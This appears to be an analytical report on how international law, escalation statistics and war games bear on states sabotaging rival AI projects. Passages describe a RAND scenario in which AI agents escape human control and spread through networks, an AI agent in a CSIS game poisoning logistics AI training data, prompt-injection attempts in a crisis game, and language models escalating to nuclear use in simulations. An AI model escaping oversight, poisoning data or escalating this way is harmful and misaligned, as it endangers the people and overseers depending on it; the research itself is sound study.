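
A state that sabotages an AI project because it fears the result has suffered no attack, so to claim self-defense it would have to argue that one was imminent. The traditional standard comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote in 1842 that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser test, which Australia has adopted. Under this test, a state may act at its last opportunity to defend itself, but only if the other side is clearly committed to launching an armed attack. The African Union's 55 members doubt that the Charter permits even this in cyberspace, and France rejects preventive self-defense altogether.

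Training a powerful model does not meet either test. Even a government that was sure its rival would dominate it within two years would have a motive for preventive war but no evidence of an imminent attack. Its case would be stronger if it had evidence that the rival had decided to use the finished system to disable the government's nuclear forces. The government could not justify sabotage as a countermeasure either, because no general rule of international law forbids a country to train such a model.

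The plea of necessity, a narrower option, can excuse a state for breaching international law to protect a vital interest from grave and imminent danger, even if the affected state has done nothing wrong. France would invoke it only for peaceful measures that do not seriously harm a vital interest of the affected state. A government might have a case if it quietly interrupted a foreign system that was about to escape its developers' control, but not if its aim was to preserve its own lead.

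### Four acts against an AI project

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical acts by one state against a project on another's territory. The answers are estimates, since the court has never ruled on a cyber operation of this kind.

| Act | Use of force? | Armed attack? | The victim's main lawful options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run unnoticed | Probably not | No | Retorsion; perhaps countermeasures, once it finds out |
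| Erasing model weights | Disputed, probably not | Very unlikely, unless essential services fail | Retorsion and probably countermeasures |
| Cutting a data center's power, with deaths in a nearby hospital | Probably | Yes on the American view; otherwise disputed | Countermeasures; perhaps self-defense |
| Drone strike on a data center | Yes | Probably | Self-defense, if necessary and proportionate |

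Corrupting a training run is highly invasive, but a run whose failure passes for the developers' own mistake hurts nobody, leaves the machines working, and gives nobody a way to measure how good the model would have been. The sabotage may not meet the Tallinn experts' agreed minimum for a breach of sovereignty. The rule against intervention also fits poorly because it requires coercion, and it is hard to coerce a government that does not know anything has happened. The law therefore provides the least coverage for the sabotage that is easiest to deny. France might see it differently if the model was meant for its armed forces.

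Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. If there are backups and an attacker erases one copy, the company might lose a few hours. If the attacker destroys every copy, the company loses months of work and perhaps billions of dollars, although the chips are unharmed. That looks like the lasting loss of function the Tallinn experts had in mind, so countermeasures would probably be lawful. A loss to one company is still far from the "widespread economic effects" Norway describes. If banks, hospitals and government offices depended on the model and stopped working, the erasure could be an armed attack under the French view.

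In the third case, the attackers want only to stop the data center, but a hospital on the same power line loses electricity, its generator fails and four patients die. Koh said that cyber activities that "proximately result in death" would likely be a use of force. Australia counts indirect consequences if the attacker could reasonably have expected them, and deaths are a foreseeable result of cutting power to a hospital. It is less clear whether this is also an armed attack. In the oil platforms case, the court gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had specifically aimed at American ships, so the attacker's lawyer would stress that nobody had aimed at the hospital. The United States would not need to settle that question before claiming self-defense, but most other governments would.

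A drone strike is the easiest case because it is an ordinary military attack. The court said that the mining of a single warship might be enough for an armed attack, so the destruction of a large data center probably would be too, even if the building was empty. A drone that damaged one cooling unit might fall short of an armed attack. The victim could reply with missiles or a cyberattack, since the response need not match the kind of attack. But it would have to show that force was necessary to stop or prevent further attacks. A strike on the attacker's own data centers months later would look like a reprisal, which the law forbids.

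Which country has been attacked also depends on where the data center is. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned ship not flying the American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, a strike on an American company's data center in the Persian Gulf would be an attack on the country hosting it. The United States could join in that country's defense only if the country declared itself a victim and asked for help.

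### What the law can and cannot settle

International law gives hostile governments a shared vocabulary. All five permanent members of the Security Council, including China and the United States, have accepted in UN expert reports that the Charter applies to cyber operations. By early 2026, 17 NATO allies had published their own positions on how international law applies in cyberspace (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). If Washington called an outage a "violation of sovereignty", Chinese officials could infer that it was not claiming a right to strike back, whereas "armed attack" would give them reason to prepare for a military response.

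The same terms help a government justify its actions. Allies and legislatures are more likely to support a response that has a recognized legal basis, and NATO's promise of collective defense rests on Article 51. A government that wants to avoid a fight can also use the law to justify restraint by finding that an incident was serious but not an armed attack.

No court or council is likely to impose such a finding during a crisis. The judgment on the oil platforms came 15 years after the second American attack, and the United States refused to take part in the later stage of the Nicaragua case. Under Article 27, the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions on enforcement.

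The legal category of an act is also a poor guide to whether war will follow. Japan responded to American sanctions in 1941 by going to war. In 1988, the United States sank Iranian warships in an operation that the International Court of Justice later found disproportionate, but this did not lead to a wider war between the two countries.

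## What statistics show about sanctions, cyber operations and escalation

Japan responded to sanctions by going to war in 1941, but most states under sanctions do not attack anyone. One case cannot show how often limited harm leads to fighting, so political scientists have collected records of many sanctions, cyberattacks and military interventions and looked for patterns.

### Sanctions and military disputes

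Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, asked whether sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They found that a militarized dispute is more likely after one state sanctions another, especially if the sanctioning state is a democracy. In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

They explained this with a theory of signals. Sanctions that cost the sender a lot show that it cares about the issue, which may persuade the target to give in. Democratic leaders face pressure at home to keep sanctions cheap, and a target may take cheap sanctions as a sign of weak resolve. The leaders have also taken a public stand, so they find it hard to back down when the target refuses.

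In *Sanctioning violence*, Peterson and Drury studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and found that a state was more likely to start a dispute with a country that other states had sanctioned. They think sanctions make other states less reluctant to attack the target. Another possibility is that aggressive countries attract both sanctions and enemies.

All of this research is open to the same doubt, because governments mostly impose sanctions where relations are already bad. Sanctions can therefore appear to raise the risk of a dispute even when they have no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states, of which 100 are hostile and 900 friendly. Each year a hostile pair has a 10 percent chance of a dispute and a friendly pair a 1 percent chance, with or without sanctions. If half the hostile pairs and 2 percent of the friendly ones have sanctions, about 7.6 percent of the sanctioned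 pairs will have a dispute each year, compared with about 1.5 percent of the others. This fivefold difference arises only because sanctions are more common among hostile pairs.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing pairs of states with similar alliances, trade and past disputes. But they can't observe everything that makes a government expect a fight, and that expectation may be why it imposed sanctions. The error can also go the other way. If a government uses sanctions in place of a preventive war, as in McCormack and Pascoe's model, the data will record a sanctioned pair at peace, but not that the sanctions replaced a war. The statistics are decent evidence that sanctions are a warning sign of disputes, but much weaker evidence that they cause them.

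Applying these averages to chips is also risky. Militarized disputes include many threats and shows of force that never come near war. American limits on chip sales are meant mainly to slow China down, so China can't end them by making a concession, as the target of an ordinary sanction might. Timing also matters, because a threat to cut off trade if the target attacks gives it a reason not to, but once the trade has stopped, the target has less to lose by attacking.

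### Counting cyber incidents

The best-known statistics on cyber conflict come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and others compile from news articles and technical reports. It covers only incidents between states with an active rivalry and leaves out ordinary crime. Version 2.0, described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them, simple disruption 28 percent, and more serious attacks that degrade the target's systems 10.7 percent. On a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass death, no incident scored above six.

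The victim made a concession in 2.8 percent of the 433 cyber incidents in the dataset, down from 4.5 percent of the 266 in the previous version. Both figures work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents seem to include none. Cyberattacks look like a poor way to coerce, though they may still be a good way to steal or delay something.

The severity scores are less reassuring, with 115 incidents at level four in the new version of the dataset, 117 percent more than in the old one. That implies that their share of all incidents rose from about a fifth to more than a quarter. Some of the increase may come from better searching, since the researchers also added variables and sources.

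Valeriano and Jensen, in a Cato Institute paper using data from 2000 to 2016, concluded that cyberattacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks. Their 2018 book with Maness, *Cyber Strategy*, found that rivals tend to respond only to minor incidents, usually in kind. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept this record even though they usually side with the pessimists. They knew of no state that had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. In 2019, Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning for everyone to leave.

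The record of cyber operations has a selection problem of its own, because governments presumably avoid operations they expect to start a war. The record therefore covers operations that somebody judged safe enough to carry out. It doesn't show that a state could wreck a rival's most important AI project with as little risk as stealing the rival's email.

Newer databases are much larger but do not settle the question. EuRepoC, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, listed 4,673 incidents and 545 responses in mid-2026. *The University of Maryland’s Cyber Events Database 2.0* reports 16,382 events between 2014 and February 2026. These totals exceed the 433 rivalry incidents mostly because they include attacks by criminals and other private actors as well as states. The unit of counting can also vary. In the state-pair version of the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, an incident that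 hits several countries may appear several times, so a user could mistake one widespread attack for several.

### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, asked whether cyberattacks and physical violence drove each other during the war in eastern Ukraine. Their data cover 1,841 cyberattacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent events from February 2014 to February 2016. Their main analysis covers the period of heaviest fighting, from May 11, 2014 to February 15, 2015.

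They used vector autoregression, a method for finding out whether earlier changes in one series help predict later changes in another. Their model is:

Yₜ = Σⱼ BⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Yₜ contains four numbers for day t: violence by the Ukrainian side, violence by the rebels, and cyberattacks by each side. The B terms measure how strongly the numbers from earlier days predict today's. X stands for elections, ceasefires and holidays, which might affect all four numbers at once. The μ terms allow for a constant level and a steady trend, and e is whatever remains unexplained.

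Violence by one side clearly led to violence by the other. After a surge in rebel attacks, government operations rose and peaked about two days later, while the rebels reacted to government attacks at once. After 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for 7 percent of the variation in government operations, and government operations accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence. Cyberattacks never accounted for more than 2 percent of the variation in violence. The hackers on the two sides didn't seem to respond to each other.

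The result held when Kostyuk and Zhukov used only Russian or only Ukrainian news sources, and when they analyzed the whole period. They found a similar result for Syria in data on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016.

This study is careful, but it covers minor attacks such as flooding websites with traffic. Kostyuk and Zhukov left out long-running espionage because its intensity didn't change from day to day. The attack that cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 came after the main period they studied, and a simple count would give it no more weight than a blocked website. One explanation from their interviews was that Russia held back from more aggressive attacks to protect its access for spying. Because the two sides were already at war, the study cannot show whether a cyberattack could start one.

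CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that cyberattacks became more frequent after Russia's full invasion in 2022, but they didn't become more severe or hit different kinds of targets. According to the Carnegie Endowment, cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion a little, perhaps by disabling satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used, but did negligible damage afterward. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, argue that neither cyber nor conventional conflict directly causes the other. They think both reflect economic change, because the forces that lead modern states to trade also give them more reason to compete over information.

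Ukraine registered 1,350 cyber incidents in 2021 and nearly 6,000 in 2025, according to Ukrainian figures reported in T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War*. Over the same years, Russia moved from destructive attacks toward espionage. Because the typical Russian operation may have become less destructive while incidents increased, a count alone is a bad measure of escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) criticizes researchers for often using such counts. It proposes judging whole campaigns by fixed rules, first deciding whether a campaign counts as conflict and only then whether it escalated.

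### Efficient or deterred?

A state may limit its aggression because limited methods are the most efficient way to get what it wants, or because it fears the consequences of doing more. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) models both possibilities and tests the model on Russia's behavior since the 1990s. If Russia is deterred, it should use milder methods where the other side is more likely to go to war, whereas if it is merely being efficient, that likelihood should not affect its choice.

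*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the same research, describes a dataset of 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018. Russia acted less intensely against NATO members. It was more willing to use special forces where the deterrent threat was low, and turned to cyberattacks and election interference where the threat was high.

Delafield and colleagues also compared three countries. Estonia, a NATO member since 2004, suffered only cyberattacks in 2007. Georgia had a vague promise of membership when Russia sent in massed conventional forces in 2008. Ukraine borders several NATO members but had no guarantee, and Russia used an intermediate level of force there in 2014, relying on disguised troops and local separatists. They consider Ukraine the best evidence for deterrence, because Russia had more at stake there than in Georgia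 but used less force.

The pattern fits deterrence, but NATO members differ from Russia's other neighbors in ways besides their alliance. NATO has been reluctant to admit countries with unresolved territorial disputes, and Russia is most likely to fight in those countries. Eighty-two interventions by Russia alone are also weak evidence of what China would do. Gannon and colleagues conclude only that NATO's threat restrains Russia "in part".

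Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 complicates this result but does not refute it. A month before it began, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues warned in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (2022) that Ukraine's success against limited attacks was pushing Russia toward open war. The United States had given Ukraine $2.5 billion in military aid since 2014, and the Russian-backed separatists were slowly losing. Russia could accept defeat, put it off, or invade. On this view, Russia had preferred open war from the start but settled for limited conflict because it was deterred. Limited conflict then became less attractive, while the threat deterring open war did not grow.

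The two explanations lead to different advice for an AI rivalry. If rivals stick to quiet sabotage because it works well enough, making sabotage harder will simply reduce it. If they stick to it because they fear war, making it harder may leave them with missile strikes as their only option, the danger that *Against racing to AGI* warned of.

### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

The Atlantic Council notes that practitioners and academics long assumed cyber operations would escalate conflicts dangerously, and that research has only recently shifted opinion. The lack of escalation has at least two explanations, with different implications for the future.

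One argument, which Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) make at book length in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, is that cyber operations are bad tools for escalating. In an earlier article, which Healey and Jervis summarize, they gave several reasons. An attacker may need months to get into a system, so it may have nothing ready when a crisis breaks out. The effects are uncertain and often small. Using a weakness reveals it, and the victim can then fix it. The victim also has few military responses that would seem proportionate.

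These limits can make cyber operations useful for avoiding a fight. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump canceled air strikes at the last minute because they might have caused about 150 casualties, but he let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence.

The other explanation is that rivals have worked out limits by testing them. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed cyber persistence theory, which holds that computer networks keep states in constant contact, so a state that waits to be attacked loses ground and has to keep acting. Some feared that a more active policy would cause escalation. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation* (2018), Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that rivals learn from repeated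 clashes what the other side will tolerate, much as the enemies Schelling described found limits without negotiating. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018 and called it persistent engagement.

The theory describes the past well, but its prediction that more American operations would stabilize cyberspace has done badly. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, find no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of the policy. They complain that if attacks do not decline, the theory's supporters can only recommend more operations. One of the steepest declines they know of, in Chinese theft of commercial secrets, followed sustained political pressure from the Obama administration. Attacks might have been worse without the policy, but its supporters never said what result would count as failure.

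Healey and Snyder also doubt that rivals learn the same lesson from a clash. American intelligence agencies believe that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he took the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal for American operations. He may have meant the interference as retaliation, though Americans saw it as unprovoked. Healey and Snyder expect tacit limits to be most fragile when each side seeks dominance and thinks submission would do it great harm. A race for superintelligence would meet both conditions.

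Cyber operations may have led to little escalation because the tools were weak or because rivals observed tacit limits. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because until recently the tools were mostly weak and the stakes were mostly moderate. If weak tools are the reason, escalation could become more common as the tools improve, as they may with AI. If tacit limits are the reason, a change in what the rivals are competing over would matter more than better tools.

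### Why the calm may not last

Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in quiet times but can increase it in a serious crisis, when there is more room for provocation and mistakes. Almost all the evidence comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers had few crises that might have led them to fight each other.

Healey and Jervis disagree with the optimists partly over what escalation means. Martin Libicki, a cyber strategist, counts an act as escalation only if it is more intense, crosses a significant threshold and responds to an earlier act. Healey and Jervis drop the last condition. A government that has put up with a series of intrusions may finally react to all of them, and a study that matches each attack to its reply would miss this.

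By a broader measure, cyber conflict has grown for decades. The Pentagon's central cyber force grew from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Foreign spies broke into American presidential campaigns in 2008 and quietly kept what they took. Russia used the same technique more boldly in 2016, publishing stolen emails to influence the election.

Staff growth is weak evidence of danger, since it may only reflect everyone's greater dependence on computers. The change in how Russia used stolen emails is stronger evidence. Still, none of these steps led to military retaliation, and the pessimists' argument depends on a kind of crisis in which it has not yet been tested.

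### What the data miss

Datasets omit the most successful sabotage because victims don't recognize it as an attack, as when an attacker ruins a training run and the developer blames its own engineers. They also omit secret retaliation, and Healey and Jervis allow that some responses that looked mild may have had a covert part. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to know. Hidden attacks that provoked nobody would make cyber operations safer than they appear, while hidden retaliation would make them more dangerous.

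These statistics also can't rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 433 incidents between rivals led to a military response, the risk could still be up to 0.7 percent per incident, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At that rate, there would be an even chance of at least one military response in the next 100 incidents. Only about 46 of the 433 were the more serious attacks that degrade systems, and for those the risk could be as high as 6 percent. These limits also assume that future attacks will resemble past ones, and the data include no attacks above level six on the severity scale.

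These studies also include no government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence, so statistics from embargoes and website outages can't show how that belief would change a government's actions. Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest real cases, since they also involve a state trying to stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage, but there have been too few for this kind of analysis.

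## Survey experiments, war games and AI crisis exercises

Researchers can ask people to imagine a rival on the verge of superintelligence, a situation that has never occurred. They can also change one fact in an imagined crisis while holding the rest constant, which is impossible in a real one. The drawback is that players' mistakes don't cause deaths or lost elections.

### Public support for retaliation

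In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of a story and then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers probably comes from the difference between the versions.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used this method to test whether Americans react to the weapon used in an attack or only to the damage. Schneider's slides for NSI (2018) describe nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, pairing each type of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each result (economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout). The researchers could then compare support for retaliatory air strikes after, for example, a deadly cyberattack and a deadly bombing.

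According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later experiment, Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that the public was less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

The law judges a cyberattack mainly by its effects, but the public seems less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. A president could therefore have a clear legal right to strike back but only lukewarm support from voters, which makes a cyberattack less likely to lead to war. The experiment has limits, since voters do not order air strikes and a president who wanted to retaliate would try to change their minds. Someone who opposes air strikes might also support a cyberattack in response.

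Nobody is sure why people make this allowance. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism, so a lack of fear alone doesn't explain it. The experiment suggests that covertness is an important influence on support for retaliation, whether the attack is digital or physical. If covertness is the main reason, the allowance might shrink if the government could name the attacker on the first day, and it might also extend to a bombing that nobody could trace.

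In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in the magazine Inkstick, members of the public chose harsher retaliation for cyberattacks that did more harm, and deaths drew the harshest responses. They thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved about the same retaliation as several deaths. The attacker's motive and the type of target (a business, a hospital or the military) mattered less.

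These results suggest that the public would not treat the sabotage of an AI company as just a commercial matter. Erasing every copy of a leading model would probably not be a use of force, but Leal and Musgrave's respondents might want the same response as if several people had died. They would not care much that the victim was a private company.

When researchers asked a US sample to choose among possible military strikes, people preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes even when the expected casualties were the same. Cyberattacks, which provoke the least anger in the victim's public, may also be the easiest for the attacker's public to accept. That would make them both safer and more frequent.

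### Officials and experts in war games

A survey records one person's first reaction, but governments usually decide after a group has argued. War games come closer to that process. Players take the roles of officials, receive news of a crisis, choose a response and face the consequences. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the players' reasons matter as much as their decisions, particularly if a game is played only once or twice. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie designs war games at Berkeley.

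Players in games about cyber crises have mostly been cautious. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which the players representing Beijing seemed to prefer waiting, gathering intelligence and lobbying diplomatically to launching cyberattacks. The researchers then put the problem to 800 people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations that would escalate the crisis. The margin of error on the first figure is about 3.5 percentage points, but paid MTurk respondents may not resemble the wider public, let alone cabinet members.

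Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, drew on simulations and surveys to argue that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis. By October of that year, Schneider was writing of an "emerging consensus" that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory, according to *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019). But this consensus combines two separate findings: victims of cyberattacks tend not to retaliate hard, and people who want to act in a crisis can choose a cyberattack as a mild option. The first finding would make a rival's AI project safer only if the second did not make attacks on it more common.

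The largest of these games dealt with nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players work through a crisis between two nuclear states. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the team had a cyber weapon that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's. They wanted to test three ideas about new technology:

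- uncertainty about it makes states strike early;
- uncertainty makes them hold back;
- confidence in it makes them attack the enemy's weapons more aggressively.

Fearing a weakness on their own side gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon were drawn to larger campaigns against the enemy's forces. Some players with a weakness on their own side were also tempted to automate parts of nuclear command or let subordinates decide on a launch.

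This is some of the best evidence available on how people use cyber weapons in a serious crisis, because the researchers controlled what each team knew and repeated the game many times. However, the sample is smaller than the number of players suggests, because they decided in teams. If each team had five members, 580 players would yield 116 separate decisions, or 29 for each of the four versions of the game. The finding fits Schram's model, in which better tools for sabotage can lead to more risk. A government certain it could shut down its rival's data centers might plan a bigger operation than one that had doubts.

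Uncertainty about who attacked them is another reason players hesitate. In 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS ran several games about cyberattacks on the United States, and The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces its account. Players wanted to deter further attacks without starting a full-scale war, but in the China and Russia scenarios they did not retaliate quickly because they were unsure who the attacker was. "We want to impose costs but not escalate," said one player, who did not know whom to impose them on. Another saw a need both to stall while investigators worked and to act forcefully.

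This kind of restraint may not last, because a group that is waiting for proof has postponed its decision. The games provide less evidence of what it would do once the proof arrived. South Korea held back after the sinking of the *Cheonan*, but it had other reasons to fear a war.

Surveys and war games can also produce different results. When researchers compared the two methods on low-yield nuclear weapons, having such weapons appeared to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the war game. Perhaps players who expect the other side to respond think harder about the next move. It would be unwise to treat the size of a survey effect as a forecast of what officials would do.

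### Exercises about advanced AI

RAND has run many of the exercises that deal directly with an AI crisis. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its center for the geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of simulations. In the usual format, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national security officials for two hours. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players recommend another response.

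*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that no government was responsible and that AI agents have escaped human control and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

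Before they learned this, the players said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and they would want an assertive response that also preempted any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it.

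These players sound much less restrained than those in the CSIS games, but they were saying what an attack by China would mean, without knowing whether China had attacked. The deaths in Los Angeles also matter, given how strongly deaths affect the public's response in surveys. Smith and colleagues add that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players toward more aggressive action. A government might therefore tolerate a single act of sabotage more easily than one that looks like the start of a series.

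The exercise also reveals a danger specific to AI, that a developer's own system could cause damage that looks like foreign sabotage. A government that blamed its rival would then be threatening the country whose help it needed most. Players in all four runs wanted better ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

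*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario closer to the AI race. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

Some players were willing to consider measures that could make a US–China crisis less stable, even though no attack had taken place in the scenario. How seriously they considered these measures depended on what they thought a country would gain by reaching AGI first. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and were prepared to give up some of America's lead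 to reach an understanding with China.

The link between belief and aggression fits Burdette and Demelash's argument about preventive attack, but the evidence for it is limited because Predd and colleagues did not randomly assign the beliefs. People who are generally hawkish about China may be quicker to believe in a decisive lead, in which case the belief would partly result from their hawkishness. To separate the two, a researcher could have an expert tell some groups that the lead would last and others that it would soon disappear.

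In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, players faced a Chinese lead in AI. Over six runs, they favored an aggressive response that included stealing or sabotaging China's model. Theft and sabotage are among the lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder.

Six runs cannot support precise claims. Even if all six groups had made the same choice, the chance that a similar group would choose differently could be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With four runs, it could be as high as 53 percent. The participants are not a random sample of officials either. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. RAND uses the exercises mainly to discover which questions officials would need to answer and what plans they would wish they had. The exercises are better suited to that than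 to predicting a decision.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers told Axios that this concern has been rising.

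Forty-three games show that players find such an attack conceivable. They are not a basis for estimating its real-world probability, because the same small group of people designed and ran the game, and players who have spent a day on a scenario may want a dramatic ending. Players also took military action in at least one other AI war game, where conventional missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's computing stock. Players of Intelligence Rising have also reached international agreements, although other players often put them under strain.

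AI can also play the opponent. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China and attacked the transport and logistics on which the American military depends. It targeted the private contractors that move the military's supplies. While the American side was busy defending many targets, the agent attacked the training data and inputs of AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. Its attacks had shifted from interrupting the system to corrupting the information that people used to make decisions.

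A careful saboteur might treat a rival's AI project the same way. But the moves came from an AI agent, so they are evidence that the tactic is available, not that Chinese officers would choose it. Defense One (2026) reported in July on a similar problem in a China–Taiwan crisis game for US lawmakers, in which attackers tried to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

### Language models in nuclear crises

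Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, replaced human players with language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

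Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. The table shows the share of those 14 plays in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

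The last column covers only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to that level.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made an opponent comply.

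In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with a fixed last turn, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won six of eight. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more of the same, so they were unprepared when it escalated. Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

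King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) led with the claim that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. This overstates the paper's finding, which was that both sides sent nuclear signals, including alerts and demonstrations, in 95 percent of games. The rate of actual nuclear use in the paper's table is more disturbing.

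Panda and Reddie object to treating such games as evidence about war between people. They argue that war games exist to study human judgment under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about language models. They also suggest that one reason for the models' aggression is that they learned from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials tend to express their doubts in private.

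A direct comparison of people and language models supports the objection. Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to language models playing the same roles. The models were significantly more aggressive than the people, as Payne himself reports.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that the aggression comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put two AI-run nuclear states into a border crisis and let them set their own goals. The states avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot say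 which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times.

Models chose nuclear use less often in a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 percent of answers, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

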